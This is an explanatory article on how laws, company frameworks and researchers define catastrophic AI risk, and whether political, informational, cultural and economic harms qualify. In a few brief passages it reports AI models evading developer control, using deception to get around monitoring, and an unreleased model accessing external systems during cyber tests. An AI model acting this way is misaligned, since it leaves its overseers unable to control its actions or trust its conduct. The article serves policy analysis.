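# Catastrophic risks from AI's social, political and cultural impacts

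## What counts as a catastrophe: size, permanence and speed

Social harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are large-scale damage that AI may do to a society's politics, information, culture or economy, as opposed to direct physical destruction. Some researchers argue that such damage could amount to a catastrophe even if no AI system helps build a weapon, causes an accident or seizes control. Others accept that the damage is serious but don't call it a catastrophe. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about definitions. Published thresholds for a "catastrophe" differ by a factor of millions, and some count only deaths, injuries and financial losses.

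A government that used AI to automatically watch its citizens and censor its critics would do political harm. Informational harm could come from false stories tailored to each reader's existing beliefs, until people in the same town cannot agree on what happened there last week. Culture would suffer if machine-made songs and stories became so common that human work lost its audience and everything began to sound alike. Economic harm would occur if firms automated jobs faster than workers could find new ones, and the gains went to whoever owned the AI systems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to grade 24 AI risks, including versions of all four harms.

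### Four meanings of "risk"

People who disagree about catastrophic risk may mean different things by "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four senses. The word can refer to an unwanted event that may happen, such as a power-seeking AI system ending human control. It can refer to the cause of such an event, as when an engineer calls insufficient testing a risk. It can mean a probability, as when someone says the risk of a chatbot answering a question wrongly is about 5 percent. Or it can mean an expected value, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. In Kasirzadeh's example, a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1 percent of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

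The claim that AI disinformation is a catastrophic risk could mean that a society which can no longer agree on facts is itself a catastrophe, or that disinformation helps to cause another one, such as a civil war. It could also mean that the bad outcome is likely. A critic who replies that disinformation rarely changes how people vote disputes one version of the claim about likelihood, but doesn't address how bad the outcome would be.

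Expected value does not distinguish a catastrophe from a smaller but more likely loss. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 billion, yet only the first includes an outcome that most people would call a catastrophe. Writers on very large disasters therefore tend to define their subject by magnitude. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) describes risk in general as probability times magnitude, and global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability. Calculating expected value also requires a common unit, which is hard to find for harms such as the loss of a free press, because they have no agreed price of the kind insurers can put on a medical claim.

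### Global catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Its examples include social harms, such as worldwide tyrannies and economic collapse, as well as volcanoes and pandemics. Bostrom and Cirkovic set no exact cut-off for size. They consider an event that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, too small. They would count one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escaped.

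They also sort risks by scope and intensity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, meaning the harm reaches everyone who could exist later. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, which includes death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. A global catastrophic risk has at least global scope and at least endurable intensity. The Spanish flu qualifies, but a recession in one country doesn't because its scope isn't global.

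The grid puts genocide in the local row, but the book's list of past global catastrophes, which is based on deaths, includes the Nazi genocides and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Damage inside a single country can therefore qualify if it kills enough people. It is much less clear how much damage would qualify if nobody died.

Existential risk is a narrower idea because the harm must be permanent. Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Kasirzadeh quotes, covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans, a world where civilization has collapsed and cannot recover, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives in a terrible form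 with little or no value.

A purely political or cultural harm can be existential without killing anyone if it leads to an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord distinguishes three kinds, as the EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains: an undesired dystopia, which nobody living in it wants; an enforced one, which some people want; and a desired one, which most or all people want. An enforced dystopia is roughly what people fear from a permanent dictatorship. The desired kind is closer to the cultural worries, because people's values could change until they were content with a world that had lost most of what made it worth having.

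Systemic risk comes from finance, where it usually means the danger that linked failures bring down a whole financial system. The European Union's AI Act gives the term a different meaning. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the definition in Article 3(65), which has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind today's chatbots.
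- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, and the damage need not last. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, an explanatory passage, lists negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false content. It also lists chain reactions that could affect "an entire city", a much smaller scale than any in the literature on global catastrophe.

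Academic usage is at least as broad. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* draws on 86 papers and lists 13 categories of risk, including democracy, information, the economy, concentrated power and irreversible change to social structures and cultural norms. The review records the risks scholars have described without judging how plausible they are, so the list is not evidence that any of them will happen.

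### The thresholds side by side

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has the lowest numerical threshold. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

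Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The study needed one scale for very different harms, so it used five grades: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The top grade required more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

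Forecasting tournaments have used a far higher threshold. The best-known, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June through October 2022 and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction.

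| Source of the definition | Deaths | Money | Other harm | Condition on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 (serious injuries count too) | More than $1 billion in property damage | None | A single incident |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Civilization-scale intangible harm | Five-year forecast |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million is enough; 10,000 is too few | $10 trillion is enough; $10 billion is too little | Worldwide tyranny is a candidate, with no figure | None |
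| Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament | More than a tenth of humanity | None | None | Within five years |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Harm to rights, security, democratic processes or society as a whole | None |

The highest death toll in the table is about 16 million times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from the definitions' different purposes. Unlike a tournament about human survival, a law that makes companies assess and report dangers has reason to cover events long before they threaten the world. Still, the definitions all use the same word, even though California's threshold is well below the level that Bostrom and Cirkovic dismiss as too small, and the Delphi threshold falls in the range they leave vague.

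The figures also imply very different exchange rates between lives and money, although nobody presents them that way. Dividing the money threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per casualty in SB 53, $1 million per death in Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figures, and $100,000 per death on the Delphi scale. On the Delphi scale, a $200 billion loss that kills nobody is catastrophic, while a disaster that kills 900,000 people can be only severe.

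After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a $50 billion loss without a grade. They acknowledge that the entries within a grade may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that nobody can remove, might belong in the same grade as 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. This hundredfold uncertainty directly affects how political harm is graded.

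The experts graded "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" as one of the 24 risks, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers damage to culture. An expert who feared that human art would lose its place in society had to grade that harm under headings such as financial loss or civil rights.

### Three dimensions in one word

The word "catastrophe" combines at least three properties of an event: how much damage it does, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how fast it arrives. These properties can vary separately. The Black Death was an enormous disaster, but Europe recovered. When the last speaker of a language dies, the loss is permanent, though small on any scale in the table.

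Most of the thresholds measure size, but permanence separates existential risk from other catastrophic risks. According to the EA Forum's entry on existential catastrophe, a collapse of civilization qualifies only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse from which people later recover is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Speed gets less attention because it usually appears in the details of a definition, such as a limit of one incident or five years. These limits can change whether something counts as a catastrophe even when the total damage is the same. If an AI-driven decline caused 800 million early deaths spread evenly over 25 years, each five-year period would contain 160 million, about 2 percent of humanity, and the tournament's threshold would never be met. Likewise, a thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people would kill 40,000 in total,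 but none would meet California's threshold. Ord makes speed part of the concept by treating an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event". Kasirzadeh disputes this and argues that smaller disruptions could add up to an irreversible collapse.

The habit of mixing these dimensions affects how people classify AI risks. Kasirzadeh, who also counts cyberattacks, privacy leaks and environmental damage as social risks, observes that writers usually separate "existential" from "social" risks by scope and by whether a society can recover. In a 2023 interview, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton made much the same distinction, saying that the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns were different from his own and not "existentially serious". This distinction works well for a biased hiring tool or human extinction, but it has no obvious place for a harm that stays within one country, builds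 up slowly and is never reversed.

### Three cases

Whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition, as three hypothetical cases illustrate. In the first, a cyberattack shuts down hospitals and 60 people die. In the second, a court annuls a national election because of online manipulation, and the country votes again. In the third, surveillance and control of information permanently end competitive elections in a country without causing any deaths.

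| Definition | Cyberattack kills 60 | Court annuls an election | Country loses elections for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if a frontier model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control | No | No |
| Delphi scale | No: "substantial" | No: "minor" | Probably not: "severe" |
| Global catastrophic risk | No | No | Not in a single small country |
| Tournament | No | No | No |
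| Existential risk | No | No | Only if it closes off humanity's future |
| Systemic risk in the EU AI Act | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Sixty deaths are enough to meet California's threshold, but its definition also depends on who controlled the model. If criminals directed the model at every step and it stayed under their control, the same attack would fall outside the definition. On the Delphi scale, 1 to 99 deaths are "substantial", two grades below the top, and hospitals that cannot function get the same grade. The attack is far too small to meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. It could still involve a systemic risk in the European sense, since Recital 110 mentions both offensive cyber capabilities and disruptions of critical sectors.

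The annulled election fails nearly every test for a catastrophe. Nobody has died, a second vote costs money but doesn't damage property, and the voters can choose again. Saeri and colleagues grade "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" as "minor", though an expert who thought the affair had undermined the country's institutions could rate it one grade higher. Only the EU definition could clearly include it, and only if the manipulation depended on what advanced general-purpose models can do, which would exclude a campaign of simple automated accounts.

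A country's permanent loss of competitive elections is the hardest case to classify. It does not count as a catastrophe under the tournament rules, which require casualties, or under SB 53, which requires casualties or property damage. The Delphi scale grades "authoritarian takeover" as "severe", alongside disasters that kill up to a million people. It therefore ranks this case above the deadly cyberattack, the reverse of the result under SB 53. The scale's top grade includes "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which leaves unclear whether the lock-in must also be global. The comparison with 100 million deaths suggests that it must. An expert who read the phrase the other way would have to call the loss of one small democracy catastrophic.

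The size of the country also matters. Bostrom and Cirkovic define global scope as harm to a large part of the human population, and India and China each have about a sixth of the world's people. A permanent dictatorship in a country that large might qualify on scope alone, whereas one in Iceland would not. A national dictatorship would be existential only if it spread worldwide or otherwise ruined everyone else's prospects. The EU definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, so a takeover in a distant country with few European ties might not meet it.

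People living through a takeover could not verify that it was permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the whole world that looks very likely to last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future, observers cannot be certain that one has happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans, without claiming a conclusive argument, towards judging the event by the loss of expected value. On that approach, a world dictatorship with a 90 percent chance of lasting could be an existential catastrophe on its first day, even if it collapsed ten years later. That judgement would depend on an estimate of how long such regimes last, and history has no example of a worldwide one.

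## The view that a catastrophe is a sudden event traceable to a model

Most of the rules that AI developers now work under reserve the term "catastrophic risk", or their strictest duties, mainly for events that happen at a particular time and place, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control. How long a bad regime might last is not part of this test. People can support this limit and still think that AI may do grave political or economic damage. Their argument is based on what a developer can find out and prevent before it releases a model.

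### Attribution, testing and prevention

A cyberattack on a power grid has a date, a list of victims and a trail of computer logs. Investigators can check whether a model wrote the malicious code, whether the attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, and which safeguard failed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires incident reports that give start and end dates, the chain of events, the model involved and a root-cause analysis. These requirements suit events like a cyberattack. Nobody could complete such a report for a ten-year decline in trust in newspapers, because several companies' models might have contributed to it, and so might social media, politicians and the newspapers themselves.

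Developers can also test for some dangerous abilities in advance. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place for the release. The same procedure is hard to imagine for damage to a democracy. An experimenter can measure how far a chatbot shifts volunteers' opinions in one conversation, but the effect on an election also depends on how many voters use the chatbot, what rival campaigns do and how close the race is.

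OpenAI turned this reasoning into a rule in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as risk-relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The last criterion allows for slow harms if they are irreversible, but the requirement that the danger be measurable is harder for social harms to meet.

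The harms also differ in how easily a developer can prevent them. A developer can delay a release, limit access or train a model to refuse certain requests, and refusing to help with a nerve agent blocks little lawful work. Persuasive writing is harder to restrict because vaccination campaigns, advertisers and political candidates all use it. A developer that refused every such request would block a great deal of lawful work, and if it refused only some, it would be deciding which political messages its model helps people write. Employers decide whether to cut jobs, and a developer could prevent those losses only by making its product less useful.

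The contrast is one of degree, since tests for weapons and cyberattacks are also imperfect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, and relies on a "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Tests can also go wrong, as in August 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Still, the company could trace the incident to one model, tighten the network access and permissions of its research systems, and pause its largest planned training run of that type. Nobody has a comparable list of responses for when a society becomes slightly less able to agree on facts.

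### What California's law covers

California's SB 53 puts this view into law. The legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers that prompted it. Passing the law's threshold for casualties or property damage is not enough. As AGORA's copy of the statute sets out, the harm must also come from an incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

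- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without using a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It excludes cases where the model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. Both exclusions follow from the argument about attribution, because they remove cases in which the model made little difference. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful federal programme of AI surveillance would fall outside it whatever its consequences.

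Election manipulation falls outside the definition for several reasons besides the lack of casualties and property damage. Suppose a foreign agency uses a frontier model to write millions of tailored messages and swings a national election. The agency's staff direct the campaign, so the model does not act without oversight. Even if the model ran the campaign alone, misleading voters is neither one of the four listed crimes nor a cyberattack. The effect also builds up over many messages, so it is hard to call it a single incident. If the messages set off riots that killed 60 people, the death toll would pass the threshold, but the model would still have to meet one of the listed conditions.

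Mass job loss fits the definition even less. A firm that replaces 10,000 workers with AI usually acts lawfully and on purpose, and nothing in the list describes what its model does. The workers lose future wages, which a court would probably not treat as damaged property, although the law does cover intangible property. Losses from a stock market crash caused by the layoffs would not count either, because a separate clause excludes falls in the value of equity.

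The law treats deception the same way. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" if its model uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report a model for deceiving the public unless the deception leads to one of the other harms the law covers.

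Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the large developers, but the law does not ban any model. Brookings describes the approach as transparency first, to build evidence for later regulation. That is a sensible reason to start with a narrow law, but legislators won't learn much about elections or jobs from reports about hacking, weapons and runaway models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model"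 and "frontier developer", but the law does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### New York and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York copied the requirements for safety frameworks, including the term "catastrophic risk", from California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A manipulated election and a wave of layoffs therefore fall outside both laws for the same reasons.

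The main difference is who runs the system. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will collect reports from developers and the public and can make rules. The office could probably require more detail about the risks already covered, but adding election manipulation would presumably require a new vote of the legislature, since the statute defines the covered risks.

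SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Both laws face pressure from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal either law, but SB 53 contains a clause saying it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

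### How the European Code narrowed a broad definition

The European Union began with a much broader idea in the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes harm to "the society as a whole". Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Appendix 1.1 of the Code repeats the Act's list of risk types and gives examples such as risks to democratic processes and economic security, and from the concentration of power.

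The Code gives companies two ways to identify which risks they must manage. Under Measure 2.1, a company compiles a list of possible risks from the types in Appendix 1.1, examines their characteristics and decides which of them are systemic for its model. It must then add four risks from Appendix 1.4, whatever it has decided about the others:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
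- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only social harm among the four. The Code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This would include a covert campaign to swing an election, but probably not chatbots that accidentally made people's opinions more alike, because nobody would be distorting beliefs strategically. The Code doesn't cover job losses or concentrated power unless a company itself decides that its model creates a systemic risk of that kind.

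That decision determines how much work the company must do. For every systemic risk it identifies, it must write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the Code also requires companies to define measurable tiers of capability, as shown in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code thus makes some allowance for harms that are hard to measure, but the company decides whether to identify them as systemic risks.

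Earlier drafts put more social harms on the compulsory list. The first, from November 2024, had six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination as well as persuasion and manipulation, according to DLA Piper. Persuasion and manipulation then covered election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", according to Gilbert + Tobin. The final list omits this last harm, a cultural one.

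The second draft separated risks that companies had to "treat" as systemic from those they only had to "consider". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* places large-scale harmful manipulation in the stricter group, and risks to democratic processes, economic stability and human agency in the weaker one. By the third draft, in March 2025, the weaker group had moved to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The digital-rights group CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), objected that discrimination and privacy were no longer on the main list even though the AI Act mentions both. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, civil-society groups warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify, so any risk it left out would also escape independent scrutiny.

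Eight negotiators of the AI Act, most of them current or former members of the European Parliament, also protested to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They wrote that the draft code of practice had made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which the legislators had never agreed to, and argued that a code cannot rewrite the essential parts of a law. They also accused the drafters of confusing which makers have extra duties with what those duties cover. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether its maker has extra duties, but any maker that has them must assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to democracy.

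The legal dispute is about the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's definition. The independent experts who chaired the drafting called this the core of the definition in a statement that accompanied the final text. They were arguing that the duties should apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but the same reading favours a short list of risks. It would exclude, for example, fake news that older, cheaper models can already write. The wording partly supports the drafters, because it requires the risk, and not only the model, to be specific to advanced capabilities. It also supports the lawmakers, because the same sentence names society as a whole, and those words would mean almost nothing if the list included only manipulation.

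The final text lies between the two positions. Companies must now draw on the examples of democratic processes and economic security when they compile their lists, but they can still conclude that neither is a systemic risk of their model. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes but called it too vague. The organization asked for a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It also wanted the Code to name particular threats, such as forged election records and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The organization was wrong to say that risks to democracy appear only under harmful manipulation, since Appendix 1.1 also lists them. But its broader complaint holds, because a company can consider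 a threat to elections and then set it aside.

### What the companies do about manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, appeared in late 2023 and tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories and leaves out persuasion. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its new "research categories", which cover dangers it was still learning to assess.

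OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he considered persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, partly because similar frameworks at other companies did not include it.

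One of those companies, Google DeepMind, soon changed course and in September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds only for weapons and automated AI research. However, all three companies signed the EU Code in 2025 and so committed to assessing harmful manipulation in the models it covers, whatever their own policies contain.

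That commitment led OpenAI to address the subject again. On 28 May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and names election interference specifically.

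The entry for manipulation is much less detailed than the others. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories and divides each into three tiers of capability. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers, although the Code requires measurable ones. OpenAI says this is because monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing a model beforehand. The published document is a summary, so the fuller version that the EU's regulators can see may contain more. Other companies face this difficulty too. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Code's signatories met to discuss how companies should identify manipulation scenarios.

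This record partly supports the argument from testability, because a company with strong legal reasons to produce a scale for manipulation had not published one by May 2026. But Google DeepMind did write a threshold, which suggests that the problem is difficult but not impossible, and that companies' choices also play a part.

### Harm spread over millions of conversations

The main objection to this view is that a rule built around single incidents cannot cover harm that adds up from many very small effects. Suppose 50 million voters use a chatbot with a slight political slant, and it changes the vote of one user in 500. That moves 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. No one could find an incident to report, because no single conversation did anything a user would complain about.

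Removing the single-incident rule from SB 53 would not bring the slanted chatbot under the law's definition. Even if the law added up every conversation, a changed vote is neither an injury nor damaged property. Critics who want the law to cover the chatbot would need to add a new kind of harm and a new kind of conduct, which would be a much larger change. The single-incident rule could, however, decide a fraud case. Imagine that a model acting without oversight cheats 2 million people out of $600 each, a total of $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretences is on the law's list, but the law does not define "incident", so the case depends on whether a court would treat the fraud as one incident or as 2 million.

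The European approach is better suited to this kind of harm. Under the Code, a risk can be more systemic if the model has a wide reach, or if the risk could trigger others or be hard to reverse. A company that took these factors seriously could conclude that a small slant in a model with 50 million users was a systemic risk, but the weakness of this approach is that the company judges its own product.

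Defenders of the narrow definition reply that other laws are better suited to these harms. Election law can punish a campaign that deceives voters, labour law can require notice and compensation for layoffs, and competition law can restrain a firm that dominates a market. These laws apply to whoever causes the harm, often a campaign or an employer rather than the developer. They can also be applied as the damage appears, so no one has to predict it from a laboratory test. SB 53's final provisions preserve duties under other laws, and the European Code likewise describes itself as part of a larger body of EU law.

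The reply is convincing for job losses, because governments already tax, retrain workers and pay unemployment benefits, and it is hard to see what a developer's safety test would add. It is weaker for elections, where the European Partnership for Democracy argues that the rest of the AI Act leaves large gaps. The ban on manipulative AI requires proof of significant harm and a direct causal link, and the high-risk category for election systems covers only those "intended" to influence a vote or voters' behaviour. A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, so its maker can plausibly deny that intention. Elections were left to other laws because of the problem of attribution, but those laws have the same problem.

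Election authorities also cannot see what a chatbot tells millions of people in private, but the developer can. The European Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor their models after release, and it suggests methods such as privacy-protecting analysis of usage patterns. A legislature could require the same monitoring for political influence without calling the result a catastrophe. The catastrophic-risk rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require it, because their shared definition of catastrophic risk does not cover political influence.

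## The view that smaller harms add up to collapse

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, harms of several kinds make one another worse. Disinformation might weaken trust in a government, for instance, which would then struggle to manage mass unemployment. No single harm has to be catastrophic, but together they wear down a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse that it can't reverse. This differs from the harm done by a slanted chatbot that moves 100,000 votes, where each conversation just adds a little to the total.

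Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which AI causes an existential catastrophe through one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's factories and power supplies to make more paperclips. Ord's "single decisive event" matches this hypothesis, and Ord excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Yet Ord also describes climate change as a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up. Kasirzadeh quotes that passage and says nobody had applied the point to existential risk from AI.

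The two positions are closer than they seem, because the accumulative story also ends in a collapse, which might be sudden enough to date to a particular week. Such a collapse could fit Ord's phrase if the phrase describes only the outcome. If it also describes the causes, it definitionally excludes one way civilization might end, which is a poor reason to ignore that possibility. The difference matters most for prevention, since people who watch only for a dangerous superintelligence could miss years of falling resilience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which discusses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, departs further from Ord because its scenario requires only a steady loss of human influence, not a collapse.

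### How a local disruption could spread

Kasirzadeh's argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. The parts of a modern society depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to others. A hospital, for example, needs electricity, the power company needs working telephones, and both need banks to pay their staff.

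A change can also feed back on its own cause. Reinforcing feedback makes the change larger, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Balancing feedback makes it smaller, as when high grain prices lead farmers to plant more grain. If reinforcing feedback becomes strong enough, the system may reach a critical threshold, where a small further change causes a large and sudden one. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

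In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems first each disrupt one part of society, such as the job market or the news. The disruptions spread through the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another where they interact. Each one leaves society less able to correct the next. Eventually a shock overwhelms the weakened institutions, failures cascade from one system to another, and society collapses permanently. Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag, with partial recoveries along a worsening trend.

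### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a thought experiment set in 2040 called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

Manipulation comes from AI assistants that tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to their reactions. Every success makes the next attempt easier, and convincing fakes become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Insecurity comes from criminals who break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids, and from small laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People also can no longer tell whether a message from a friend is real.

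Meanwhile, democracies have adopted mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc. Automated traders make markets less stable. Governments and companies also use surveillance data to profile people unfairly, infringing their rights.

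Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have deepened social divisions, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

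This story doesn't show that political and economic damage alone could cause a catastrophe, because it also includes engineered pathogens and a huge cyberattack. The cyberattack, which blacks out three continents, is also much larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh says could bring down a fragile society. It might be catastrophic even for healthy societies, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. A regional blackout of the kind that countries survive today would have been a better test of the idea.

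### Evidence and assumptions

Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. Some of its steps have real precedents, but the later ones have less support.

| Link | Evidence | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Local disruptions | Spyware campaigns against Greek opposition politicians and Polish civil society; self-censorship under surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe | Harm on a far larger scale, including the loss of 40 percent of jobs |
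| Interaction | Plausible pairs, such as unemployment and polarization | The harms mostly reinforce one another |
| Falling resilience | Banks became fragile before the 2008 financial crisis | AI does the same to whole societies |
| Triggering shock | Frontier models can already find and exploit unknown security flaws | A huge attack succeeds while resilience is low |
| Cascading failure | Blackouts and trading errors have spread through networks | Failures spread as readily between politics, the economy and the military |
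| Irreversible collapse | No precedent on a global scale | Recovery fails everywhere |

The evidence for cascades comes mostly from physical and financial networks, where engineers and regulators can trace the connections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the same research on infrastructure but warns that connections between systems do not by themselves show that a failure will spread. Backup equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency services may stop it.

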